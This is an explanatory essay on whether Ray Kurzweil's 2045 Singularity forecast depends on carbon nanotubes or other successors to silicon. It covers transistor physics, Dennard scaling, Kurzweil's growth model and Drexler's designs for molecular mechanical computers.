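# Carbon nanotubes, molecular electronics and the singularity forecasts that count on a successor to silicon

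## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence makes change too fast and deep for people to foresee. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good gave an early argument that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, and so on. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has done the most to attach dates to the idea, and he expects the Singularity around 2045.

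Kurzweil's argument, unlike Good's, depends on the price of computers. In a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said he bases most of his predictions on one chart, which plots how many calculations per second (cps) a constant dollar buys. On a logarithmic scale, the line is roughly straight from 1939 to the 2020s. Silicon transistors produced the later part of that growth, but they cannot shrink forever. Extending the line to 2045 therefore means assuming either that silicon can still improve a great deal or that another technology will replace it.

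### Two claims in one

In his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that any one method of building computers brings exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then a different method continues the growth. Each method follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Kurzweil calls these methods "paradigms", and those in hardware include vacuum tubes and integrated circuits (many transistors on a single piece of semiconductor). He counts integrated circuits as the fifth paradigm and expects the sixth to be three-dimensional molecular computing.

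The general claim is that the growth of computing per dollar will outlast silicon. The more specific claim is that carbon or molecular hardware will supply that growth. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil called carbon nanotubes the best bet.

The general claim that the curve will continue could hold even if nanotubes fail. The 2001 essay already listed three-dimensional silicon chips, optical computing, DNA computing and quantum computing as other ways to continue it. Two decades later, Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* introduced the same trend by saying only that "new technologies" will succeed transistors once these reach their physical limits. Conversely, an excellent nanotube transistor might do nothing for the curve if it cost ten times as much as the silicon one it replaced, because the curve depends on price as well as speed.

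### How a transistor switches

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch. Current enters at one terminal, the source, crosses a region called the channel, and leaves at another, the drain. The gate is an electrode that sits over the channel, separated from it by a thin insulating layer. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, compares the gate to an electrostatic valve. A large enough voltage on the gate draws mobile charges into the channel until they bridge the gap between source and drain, and current flows. When the voltage drops to near zero, the charges no longer bridge the gap.

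In practice, the transistor never turns off completely. The current that still gets through, called leakage, wastes power as heat. Some charge tunnels through the insulating layer when that layer is only a few atoms thick. Some also leaks from source to drain, beneath the part of the channel that the gate controls. Ye, Ernst and Khare (2019), in *The Last Silicon Transistor*, describe why leakage from source to drain got worse with every generation. As channels became shorter, the voltage on the drain began to open its own conducting path. Chipmakers responded by thinning the channel and wrapping the gate around more of its sides. They are interested in very thin materials mainly for this reason.

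Standard chips pair each n-type transistor with a p-type, a design called CMOS. Electrons carry the current in an n-type transistor, and positive "holes", places where an electron is missing, carry it in a p-type. In the simplest CMOS circuit, the inverter, one input wire connects to the gates of both transistors. A high voltage turns the n-type on and the p-type off, which connects the output to ground. A low voltage does the opposite and connects the output to the power supply. Except during switching, one of the two transistors is always off, so hardly any current runs straight from the supply to ground.

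*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) estimates that an early CMOS processor used roughly a tenth of the power of a similar chip in the older n-type-only design. Engineers invented CMOS in 1963, but the industry did not adopt it for big chips until the 1980s, when heat forced the change. A material that replaces silicon in CMOS has to provide both good n-type and good p-type transistors.

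### Moore's law, price-performance and doubling times

Moore's law is a projection about the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for the whole history of faster and cheaper computers. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, projected that this number would double every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that in 1975 he slowed the rate to a doubling every two years. This is the version in use today. Intel's *Press Kit* on the law adds the condition that the doubling comes with minimal rise in cost.

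Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. If a new chip has twice the transistors of the old one, does twice the work and costs twice as much, the transistor count has kept to Moore's law but price-performance has not changed. Better circuit design or cheaper manufacturing can also raise price-performance without adding transistors. Kurzweil prefers it as a yardstick because it includes these gains and applies to machines that had no transistors.

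A weakness of this measure is that a "calculation" is not a fixed unit. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil noted that his figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple operations that neural networks use, which he estimated were at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. At the pace he then assumed, that difference equals about six years of progress. Anyone comparing his curve with the record therefore needs to know which kind of calculation it plots.

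The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and small differences in it have very large effects. Over t years, a quantity with a doubling time of T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T). Twenty years is slightly more than the time left between now and 2045:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | about 1,050,000 times |
| 2 years | 10 | 1,024 times |
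| 3 years | 6.7 | about 100 times |

Whether computing per dollar doubles every year or every three years may sound like a detail. After two decades it is a ten-thousandfold disagreement.

The formula can also be used to find the doubling time from the total increase. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings over the roughly eighteen years to the end of his data, or one about every sixteen months. Errors in the total have little effect on the doubling time. On Science Friday, Kurzweil gave 0.000007 cps per dollar for 1939 and 135 billion for the latest machine, and called this a 75-quadrillionfold increase. His two figures actually give about 19 quadrillion, but the difference is a factor of about four, or two doublings out of more than fifty.

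### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For about thirty years smaller transistors were also faster and used less energy each. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained in 1974 why this could work, and engineers call the pattern Dennard scaling. The power that a circuit uses in switching is

P = α f C V²

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each cycle, f the clock frequency, C the capacitance (how much charge it takes to raise the voltage by a given amount) and V the supply voltage.

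If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, each transistor takes up half the area. Capacitance also falls by a factor of 1.4, and if the designer lowers the voltage by the same factor, the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Power per transistor is multiplied by 1.4 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4)², which is about one half. Because power and area both halve, the chip gives off no more heat per square centimetre, even though it has twice as many transistors and each is faster.

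All of this depends on lowering the voltage. Horowitz and colleagues found that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts into the mid-1990s, then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre. It nearly stopped falling at the 130-nanometre generation, where that rule gives 1.3 volts. At 22 nanometres, which reached the market in 2011, the same rule would have given 0.22 volts, about the voltage needed to turn a transistor on.

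The turn-on voltage, or threshold, cannot simply be lowered as well, because electrons at room temperature have a spread of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier in a channel that is supposed to be off. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (Bharadwaj, Thovelil and colleagues, 2025) puts the resulting minimum at 60 millivolts of gate voltage for each tenfold change in current. A transistor that must leak 100,000 times less current when off than it carries at its threshold therefore needs a threshold of at least 300 millivolts, however small the transistor is. Each 60-millivolt reduction in the threshold multiplies the leakage by up to ten.

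At about the same time, the insulating layer under the gate became too thin to shrink further. According to The Shape of Code's blog post *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), the layer leaked significantly once it was less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers fixed the leakage in 2007 with a hafnium-based insulator, but they had no comparable fix for the voltage.

With the voltage fixed, the same 1.4-fold shrink with a 1.4-fold faster clock leaves each transistor's power unchanged but halves its area, so heat per square centimetre doubles with every generation. Even if the clock speed stays the same, heat per square centimetre rises 1.4-fold. Designers had also used up their room for extra heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density in microprocessors had already grown thirtyfold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers had raised clock rates much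 faster than the transistors improved.

Clock rates levelled off in the mid-2000s. In 2019, Ye and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 4 gigahertz and the heat that a chip can reasonably shed at about 100 watts per square centimetre, a figure that had not changed for a decade. The number of transistors kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra ones to add processor cores, which helps with any job that can be divided into parts that run in parallel.

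Moore's law could therefore continue, and price-performance could keep improving, after clock speeds stopped rising. But the energy of each switching event had become the main constraint, and Ye and colleagues concluded that faster clocks would need more efficient transistors than silicon alone can provide. The 60-millivolt floor comes from temperature and also applies to ordinary nanotube transistors, so any advantage has to come from how easily charge moves through the channel and how well the gate controls it.

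### The candidates

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, rolled into a seamless tube about a nanometre wide. How the sheet is rolled determines whether the tube conducts like a metal or behaves as a semiconductor, and a transistor channel requires a semiconductor. Bharadwaj and colleagues put the metallic share at about a third in uncontrolled growth. In a clean tube, electrons can travel more than a micrometre without scattering, which is much further than the length of a modern channel.

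Graphene is the sheet of carbon atoms that forms a nanotube when rolled up. Charge moves through it very quickly, but it has no band gap, the range of energies electrons cannot have that allows a semiconductor to block current. A transistor with a plain graphene channel therefore never fully turns off.

Molecular electronics means circuits in which single molecules, or single layers of molecules, act as switches, wires or memory. Kurzweil traces the idea to Avi Aviram of IBM and Mark Ratner of Northwestern University in the early 1970s. One of Kurzweil's examples is rotaxane, a molecule with a ring-like part that can switch between two states and so store a bit.

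Atomically precise manufacturing is a proposed way of making things, including computers, with machines that put each atom or molecule in its designed position. Its best-known advocate is the engineer Eric Drexler. If it worked, it could in principle produce nanotube or molecular circuits without the disorder that comes from growing them in bulk.

Three-dimensional integration, which means building or stacking circuits in several layers, is a separate idea. Kurzweil's name for the sixth paradigm joins "three-dimensional" to "molecular", but silicon circuits can be stacked too. His 2005 book describes a company, Matrix Semiconductor, that was already selling silicon memory chips with stacked planes of transistors. Logic is following, and Samuel K. Moore describes in *Intel's Stacked Nanosheet Transistors Could Be the Next Step in Moore's Law* an Intel circuit that puts the n-type transistor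 of a CMOS pair directly on top of the p-type one, called a CFET. Success in stacking silicon would support Kurzweil's general claim but not the specific one. Stacking alone does not reduce the energy of a switching event, so the heat limit remains.

### Who disagrees, and about what

Kurzweil expects a successor to silicon because earlier computing paradigms had successors. He has argued that the pressure to develop the next paradigm grows once people see the end of the current one approaching. Drexler and others who favour molecular machinery start from physics and engineering design, and ask what computers such machines could build. Sceptics reply that nothing guarantees another successor, however many there have been. A more recent view is that forecasts of powerful AI can now rest on more silicon, more spending and better algorithms, which would make the search for a new material much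 less important than it was in 2005.

The parties disagree on whether price-performance has kept to the projected curve since 2005, and on how much longer silicon can sustain that pace. A useful processor needs billions of nearly identical nanotube transistors, and they dispute whether anyone can make these at a price that competes with silicon. They also disagree on whether molecular electronics and graphene ever came close to a working computer, and on how many more doublings physics allows any successor to deliver.

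## Kurzweil's case for a sixth hardware paradigm

Kurzweil's main evidence that something will replace silicon is a chart in the 2001 essay. It shows how many instructions per second $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. About the first sixty years of the chart come before integrated circuits, so Moore's law cannot explain them.

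### Five paradigms and one curve

Kurzweil sorts the machines into five paradigms by how they worked. Electromechanical calculators processed the 1890 US census. Relays, which are switches operated by an electromagnet, ran a British code-breaking machine in the Second World War. Vacuum tubes ran the computer that the broadcaster CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and separately packaged transistors ran the machines used in the first space launches. Integrated circuits are the fifth paradigm.

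By Kurzweil's reckoning, computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Steady exponential growth would be a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's line bends upward because each new S-curve is steeper than the last and levels off at a higher point.

The chart shows only that computing has had successors before, but Kurzweil's 2005 book also explains why they were ready when needed. When a paradigm starts to level off, research money moves to possible replacements, and by then one of them usually works in some niche market. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes to get more computing for the money. In a talk published around 2003 by Edge, an online science magazine, Kurzweil said that this ended when the smaller tubes could no longer hold their vacuum. Around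 1960, transistors already had a solid market in portable radios, so computer makers could adopt an existing product.

This is the best part of the argument because it gives a cause for the pattern and a way to check it. If silicon is close to its limit, its successor should already be on sale somewhere.

The standard objection is that exponential growth in nature stops, as it did when rabbits in Australia multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil answers that computing draws on resources that do not run out in the same way. Each generation of computers provides better tools for designing the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep supplying new ideas. He accepts that physics sets a limit, but he thinks computing will not reach it during the period that matters for the Singularity. Critics doubt that four past transitions are enough evidence to predict a fifth.

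Kurzweil is more confident about the curve than about any one technology on it. In the 2005 book, he compares technological progress to a gas, where the laws of thermodynamics predict the temperature and pressure of the whole even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He also describes a stage in the life of a technology, which he calls "the false pretenders", when a newcomer threatens the established product but fails because it lacks something essential. People conclude that the old product is safe, and then a different newcomer replaces it. Compact discs, for example, replaced vinyl records after cassette tapes had failed to.

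Kurzweil's examples of false pretenders are consumer goods, but the idea could also apply to carbon nanotubes. If nanotubes failed, he could call them a false pretender and keep the forecast. That makes the general claim hard to refute, at least until computing per dollar has stalled for so long that no successor can make up the lost time.

### Why the growth speeds up

Kurzweil offers a small mathematical model of the acceleration. It has three quantities:

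- V, the computing power that a fixed sum buys
- W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers
- N, the amount spent on computation

The model first assumes that V is proportional to W, so that doubling the knowledge doubles the computing per dollar. It then assumes that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, because people use computers to design computers. The appendix to the 2005 book, where Kurzweil sets this out most clearly, writes the two assumptions as

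V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. W grows in proportion to its own size, so at this stage W and V both grow exponentially with a fixed doubling time.

The acceleration comes from N. Spending on computation has also grown exponentially, and twice the spending puts twice as many computers to work. The second equation becomes dW/dt = c₂NV, with N = c₃e^(c₄t), and the solution is

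W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps getting shorter. (The 2001 essay reaches the same conclusion by faulty algebra. Its final expression has an exponent that grows only with the square of time, which is slower than a double exponential.)

Kurzweil's result depends heavily on the assumption that V rises in proportion to W. He calls this conservative because the gains in computing per dollar from separate inventions, such as CMOS, a better wiring method and a better processor design, multiply one another. But ideas can get harder to find. Suppose V rose only with the square root of W, so that each doubling of performance required a fourfold increase in knowledge. Under the same equations, computing per dollar would then follow an ordinary exponential and, in the long run, grow no faster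 than spending.

The model also has no term for materials, so it cannot represent a transistor that can't shrink further or a successor that isn't ready. It describes how fast computing improves as long as some technology can still be improved. The belief that there will always be such a technology has to come from the history of the five paradigms.

### The formula

For actual numbers, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines:

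cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11, or −5, so a thousand dollars bought one calculation every 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The first term of the exponent grows 3.4-fold per century. For 2025 it is 6 × 3.4^1.25, or 27.7, and subtracting 11 gives an exponent of 16.7. For 2045 it is 6 × 3.4^1.45, or 35.4, which gives an exponent of 24.4.

| Year | cps per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
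|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 14 months |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^16 | 11 months |
| 2045 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 8 months |

Kurzweil's projected curve rises by a factor of about 48 million between 2025 and 2045, which is roughly 25 doublings in 20 years. Doubling once a year would give a factor of about one million. His projection therefore requires silicon's successor to improve faster than silicon ever did on his chart.

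The formula's numbers come from fitting past data, not from the model of V, W and N. The model matches the fitted curve only if spending grows by about 1.2 percent a year. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil says the semiconductor industry's revenue grew by 18 percent a year from 1958 to 2002. If N grew that fast, the model would predict far greater acceleration than his chart shows. The model therefore gives a reason to expect some acceleration, but little support for any particular value for 2045.

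### How he arrives at 2045

The 2005 book compares the computing hardware that the world makes in a year with the combined capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the argument from passages in different parts of the book. With the arithmetic filled in, it goes like this:

1. One human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 cps. Ten billion people together have 10^26.
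2. The world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation around 2005 and will spend $1 trillion a year by 2030. That is a billion purchases of $1,000 each.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 cps. A billion such purchases add 10^26 cps in a year, about as much as all human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 cps. A billion purchases then add 10^35 cps in a year, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

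Kurzweil sets the Singularity at 2045, when he expects machines to exceed human capacity a billionfold. He does not place it in the early 2030s, when he expects them only to match human capacity, because he does not consider that a profound expansion of intelligence.

The figure for the brain comes from estimating the computing needed to reproduce one part of it and scaling up. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, did this for the retina. Kurzweil reports that Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges and movements ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. That makes a billion instructions per second for 0.02 grams of neurons. The brain weighs 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Estimates from models of the auditory system and the cerebellum came to between 10^14 and 10^15,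 and Kurzweil used 10^16 to be cautious. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19.

In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1997), Moravec observed that the computing power available to a typical AI or robotics program had doubled every year since 1990, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. He expected fully intelligent machines within a few decades. Like Kurzweil, he used price trends to argue that they would arrive much sooner than the slow progress of early AI suggested.

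Another forecast from this period, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), put the convergence between 2030 and 2040, when single machines would approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined. The forecast assumes that computers get about 1,000 times faster per decade and is explicitly conditional on Moore's law not breaking down.

Errors in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing needs change his Singularity date surprisingly little. He calculates that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing than he thought, the Singularity would come about eight years later, and if it needed a billion times more, about 21 years later. The delays are this short only if doubling times stay very short. With a doubling time of two years, they would be 20 and 60 years.

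Kurzweil's own numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The formula gives 10^24.4 cps per $1,000 in 2045, about a fortieth of what step 4 needs. It reaches 10^26 only in 2049, the date in the book's appendix. Computing per dollar would have to double about every five months to go from 10^17 in, say, 2032 to 10^26 in 2045. A four-year discrepancy is small for a forecast made forty years ahead, but it means that 2045 is a round date rather than a calculated one.

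AI Impacts' more serious objection is that nothing in the argument explains the factor of a billion. If machines as capable as all of humanity arrive in the early 2030s, it is unclear why the disruption should wait another decade. AI Impacts suggests the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something drastic should already have happened. It also notes that Kurzweil compares hardware made in one year with the total stock of brains. This probably makes little difference if computers last only a few years.

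Software is the other gap. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough, and he expected researchers to learn the brain's methods by studying it in ever finer detail. AI Impacts points out that he never measures this progress in years, so it is hard to tell whether the software would be ready in time for the hardware. In *Questions and Answers*, Kurzweil defines the Singularity without any hardware total, saying it begins when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced people cannot follow. On that definition, the date depends on how well AI does research, and the 10^35 cps figure only shows how much hardware it would have.

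### Which predictions need a successor

Much of what Kurzweil forecast does not require a new chip material. The 2005 book gives several dates for when $1,000 will buy 10^16 cps, the capacity of one brain, including 2025 in the main chart and 2023 in the appendix. Kurzweil also argues for about 2020, based on two methods that work with existing materials. Chips designed for a single kind of task could raise price-performance a thousandfold, and idle computers on the internet could add more.

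Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end at about the same time. In the 2001 essay, he said it would end no later than 2019. In the 2005 book, he gave the date as before 2020 in one place and, citing Intel, as 2022 in another. Silicon would therefore carry computing almost all the way to human-level hardware, since his formula puts only about three doublings between 2020 and 10^16 cps per $1,000. His prediction that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, by conversing so well that judges take it for a person, could then come true without a sixth paradigm.

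The formula gives about 31 doublings between 2020 and 2045, nearly a third of all the doublings since 1900. If silicon had reached its limits around 2020, a successor would have had to supply all of them.

More spending could not close the gap if price-performance stopped improving. If it had stopped for good at the formula's value for 2025 (which real machines may or may not have reached), a trillion dollars a year would buy 5 × 10^25 cps annually, about half the capacity of all human brains. Reaching the billionfold excess at that price would take two billion trillion dollars a year, many millions of times the world's total output.

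Kurzweil has defended this part of the curve in two ways, one much more ambitious than the other. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how his law of accelerating returns grew from an observation about computer hardware into a claim about the purpose of the universe. On his longest timeline, intelligence has become more complex at an exponential rate since the first chemical structures formed after the Big Bang, and the Singularity is humanity's "destiny". If that were true, there would be little need to ask which material will follow silicon.

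Kurzweil (2006) gave the more modest version in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine. Kelly had criticized the book's arguments about exponential growth, citing one of its charts on which the blogger Kevin Drum had extended the trend line. The chart used logarithmic scales for both time and the pace of change, and Kurzweil agreed that nobody can extend a line on such a chart. He said that extending an exponential trend is valid only when time is on a linear scale, and that even then the forecaster has to check that suitable paradigms exist and have room left to grow. He explained that this was why he had discussed the candidates at such length.

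This is a large concession, because it means the chart of 49 machines cannot by itself support the forecast past silicon. Beyond that point, the forecast depends on how good the candidates to replace silicon are.

### Why he bet on nanotubes

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil named nanotubes as the most likely basis for three-dimensional molecular computing. Six years later he thought they were "still the best bet", mainly because of their size and speed. The logic gates on the most advanced chips of 2004 were 50 nanometres wide, about fifty times the width of a nanotube. For speed, Kurzweil cites Peter Burke of the University of California, Irvine, whose group had run nanotube circuits at 2.5 gigahertz. Burke put the theoretical limit at about one terahertz, or 1,000 gigahertz. Ordinary silicon processors already ran at a few gigahertz, so the speed advantage was still theoretical.

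Kurzweil's most striking claim, made in the 2001 essay, is that nanotube circuits filling one cubic inch would have a million times the power of a human brain. In the 2005 book, he raised this to as much as a hundred million times once the technology is fully developed. If the brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, that is up to 10^24 per cubic inch. The comparison leaves out the heat such a block would give off.

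Even if the claim about density is right, it does not establish the price of computation, which is what the curve tracks. To deliver 10^26 cps for $1,000, a manufacturer would have to sell about a hundred cubic inches (more than 1.5 litres) of this material at that price.

Kurzweil argued that self-assembly would make molecular circuits cheaper to produce. Chipmakers print circuits with light in factories that cost billions of dollars, but he expected molecular circuits to assemble themselves in small chemistry flasks. Researchers at Purdue University had already used the chemistry that joins strands of DNA to arrange nanotubes into regular structures. Some of the trillions of parts would always be faulty, so the circuits would also have to test themselves and route signals around the failures, as the internet does around a broken connection.

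Kurzweil thought the field was moving quickly. Researchers had been sorting metallic nanotubes from semiconducting ones by hand. In 2001 IBM made nanotube transistors in bulk by destroying the unwanted tubes on the wafer. Thomas Theis of IBM said that nanotubes, if the work succeeded, would let the company keep up Moore's law "in terms of density" indefinitely. In 2003 a small company called Nantero showed a wafer with ten billion nanotube junctions, made with standard chipmaking equipment. In 2004 researchers at Berkeley and Stanford built a memory circuit from nanotubes and automated the sorting. Kurzweil concluded that proofs of concept existed for all the major requirements of three-dimensional molecular computing.

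Most of these were demonstrations of single components, and the Nantero and Berkeley–Stanford devices were memory. A proof of concept shows that a component is physically possible, but it is little evidence that anyone can make billions of them cheaply, as the curve requires.

Kurzweil also described a long list of alternatives:

| Candidate | What he pointed to in 2005 | The role he expected |
|---|---|---|
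| Stacked silicon | Memory chips with several planes of transistors, already on sale | A bridge to molecular circuits |
| Single molecules | Rotaxane memory with a potential 100 gigabits per square inch | General computing |
| Electron spin | Magnetic memory chips, expected on the market within a few years | Memory, and probably some logic |
| DNA | 660 trillion cps in two spoonfuls of liquid | Special tasks |
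| Light | A system of 256 lasers doing 8 trillion cps | Special tasks |
| Quantum computers | Machines with about ten quantum bits | Special tasks |

Only some of these candidates suit general-purpose computing. In a DNA computer, every molecule has to perform the same operation at the same time, and the optical machine likewise applies one calculation to all of its beams. Kurzweil says that this suits jobs such as processing every pixel of an image, but not general-purpose programs, in which different processors follow different instructions. He expected quantum computers to remain special-purpose as well. The remaining candidates are nanotubes, other molecules, stacked silicon and perhaps spin. If molecular circuits fail, the main option left for general-purpose computing would be silicon in more layers.

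### From nanotubes to "new technologies"

Kurzweil's confidence peaked in the years after the book. Kurzweil (2007) told an audience that three-dimensional molecular computing had been controversial in 1999 but was now mainstream, and that Intel's engineers were quite confident of it. He also said that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the following year.

In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the 2045 date and the law of accelerating returns but replaces his earlier best bet with unnamed "new technologies". The forecast can therefore survive the failure of any particular material, but he does not show that a suitable paradigm is available, a step he had told Kelly was necessary.

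The second exponential has faded too, since the line on Kurzweil's newer chart is roughly straight, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. The 2001 formula predicted a doubling time of eleven months by 2025, and still falling. At a steady sixteen months, computing per dollar would double 15 times instead of 25 in the twenty years to 2045, growing by a factor of about 33,000 instead of 48 million.

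Kurzweil has changed how he defines the Singularity. In 2005, he compared the intelligence of a year's output of hardware with that of the whole human race. In his 2024 book, he expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to extend their minds many millions of times over by 2045.

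## The case for computers built by molecular machinery

Kurzweil bet on nanotubes but left open how to put billions of them in the right places at a low price. Eric Drexler starts from that manufacturing problem. He and his allies, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, argue that atomically precise manufacturing could one day make stiff parts out of diamond-like carbon, some only a nanometre wide, and assemble them into computers far denser than any chip.

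In his letters in Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler also points out that moving parts a million times smaller can cycle a million times as often, so a factory with machinery that small would produce a million times more per kilogram of equipment. It could also build more factories, which should keep the equipment cheap.

### How sliding rods compute

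Drexler's best-known computer has no transistors. Its working parts are rods about a nanometre wide that slide back and forth, and the position of a rod stands for a bit: in for 1, say, and out for 0. Each rod carries knobs, and other rods cross it at right angles. Hackaday's *Rod Logic and Graphene* (2015) describes an inverter, the simplest gate, which works roughly like this:

1. The input rod slides in or stays out. If it is in, its knob stands in the path of a knob on the output rod.
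2. The clock, a mechanism that drives the rods in a fixed rhythm, pushes on the output rod. If the input rod is in, the knobs meet and the output rod stays out. If the input rod is out, the output rod slides in.
3. Once the next gate has read the result, the clock pulls the output rod back.

The output is always the opposite of the input. If two input rods cross the same output rod and each can block it, the output rod can move only when neither does. This is a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit.

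*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes a memory register that stores a bit as the position of a small ball, with a barrier between the 0 end and the 1 end. To erase the bit, the machine lowers the barrier, lets the ball move freely, and pushes it to the 0 end with a spring-loaded rod. That push releases heat at about the Landauer limit, the minimum for erasing a bit. To write a 1, an input rod pushes the ball back against the spring before the barrier rises, and the machine later recovers most of the energy used in that push.

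Drexler's worked example is a processor with a million gates and 10,000 registers. By Freitas's account, it would fit in a cube 400 nanometres on a side, perform a billion operations per second (ten times as many as a typical desktop PC of 1998) and use 60 nanowatts. Each gate would lose 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per cycle, well below the Landauer limit, which applies to erasing bits and not to moving rods. If every register erased a bit in every cycle, the registers would give off about 29 nanowatts of heat, more than twice as much as all the gates combined.

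These amounts of heat are tiny, but the processors are so small that a solid cubic centimetre of them would give off about a million watts. Drexler's design removes the heat with a refrigerant flowing through branching pipes at nearly the speed of sound.

Freitas expects mechanical computers, including those that use rod logic, to be slower than electronic ones of similar size because they have to move whole atoms instead of electrons. He estimates that the fastest mechanical switches would take about 50 picoseconds, and thinks electronic devices could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But mechanical designs are easier to model, which makes them useful for Drexler's argument. If calculations show that even a mechanical computer could be this small, a factory able to build it could presumably build better electronic ones.

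### Computing with links and joints

Rod logic needs knobs, springs, sliding surfaces and much else. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) describes computers that need only stiff bars, called links, and joints that let the links turn.

A parallelogram made of four links, with its bottom link fixed, can represent 0 by standing upright and 1 by leaning over. If another link is added between the top and bottom, the parallelogram can still lean as long as the new link has the same length and angle as the two sides. A link at a different angle would have to swing through a different arc from the sides, so the mechanism jams.

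A "lock" uses this jam. It has two parallelograms joined by a link that starts out parallel to the sides of both. Either parallelogram can lean over, but this tilts the link and keeps the other from moving until the first has returned to its starting position.

The other component is a "balance", a bar with a joint at each end and one in the middle, like the beam of a pair of scales. Each end connects to a lock. Every bit has two input links, one that moves for 0 and one that moves for 1, and the mechanism handles a bit in two steps:

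1. One of the two input links moves. This jams one lock, so one end of the balance can no longer move.
2. The clock pushes the middle of the balance. Only the free end can move, and its movement carries the output.

Larger arrangements of locks and balances make a NAND gate, which, like NOR, is enough to build any logic circuit. Chains of locks and balances driven by a four-phase clock store bits. The parts never have to disconnect from one another.

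The two designs make different trade-offs:

| | Rod logic | Links and joints |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 16 cubic nanometres per gate | about 6,000 cubic nanometres for part of a gate |
| Clock rate | about 1 gigahertz | 100 megahertz |
| Energy | 1.3 × 10^-23 joules per gate per cycle | about 2.4 × 10^-26 joules per movement of a lock |

The newer design is hundreds of times bulkier and ten times slower, but it loses about 1/500 as much energy. Friction in the joints is proportional to speed, so a slower clock would reduce the loss further.

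All these figures are calculations. Nobody has built either computer, or even one of its gates, at molecular scale. The energy figure for links and joints comes from a simulated joint and covers only friction. Merkle and colleagues note that neighbouring joints could add to the losses, and that the computer would benefit from such low friction only if it used reversible logic, which avoids erasing bits.

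Mechanical logic is well established. Konrad Zuse completed a purely mechanical digital computer in 1938, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Material Logic* reports a full set of mechanical logic gates, though not yet a working computer made from them. The difficulty is making the parts small enough. Merkle and colleagues estimate that with ordinary micromachining, a chip 2.8 centimetres square could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's first microprocessor had in 1971. Mechanical logic has an advantage in density only if its parts can be made from individual molecules.

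### What laboratories can build

Mechanosynthesis is the proposed way to make such parts. A machine holds a reactive molecule at the end of a tool, moves it to a chosen spot and presses until a chemical bond forms. In ordinary chemistry, molecules meet at random, and the chemist relies on their differing reactivity to get the right product.

The existing machine closest to this kind of molecular machinery is the scanning tunnelling microscope. It holds a sharp tip less than a nanometre above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. In the earliest work of this kind, researchers at IBM used one to arrange single xenon atoms into the company's initials on a nickel surface. The surface held the atoms only weakly, so moving them was much easier than making or breaking strong bonds.

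Hydrogen lithography does break strong bonds. It starts with a silicon crystal whose surface is capped with hydrogen atoms. Electrons from the microscope tip knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and a gas then reacts only at the bare spots. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* that researchers have used the method to embed single atoms in silicon and make single-atom transistors. However, the gas molecules land in random orientations, and the method works for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

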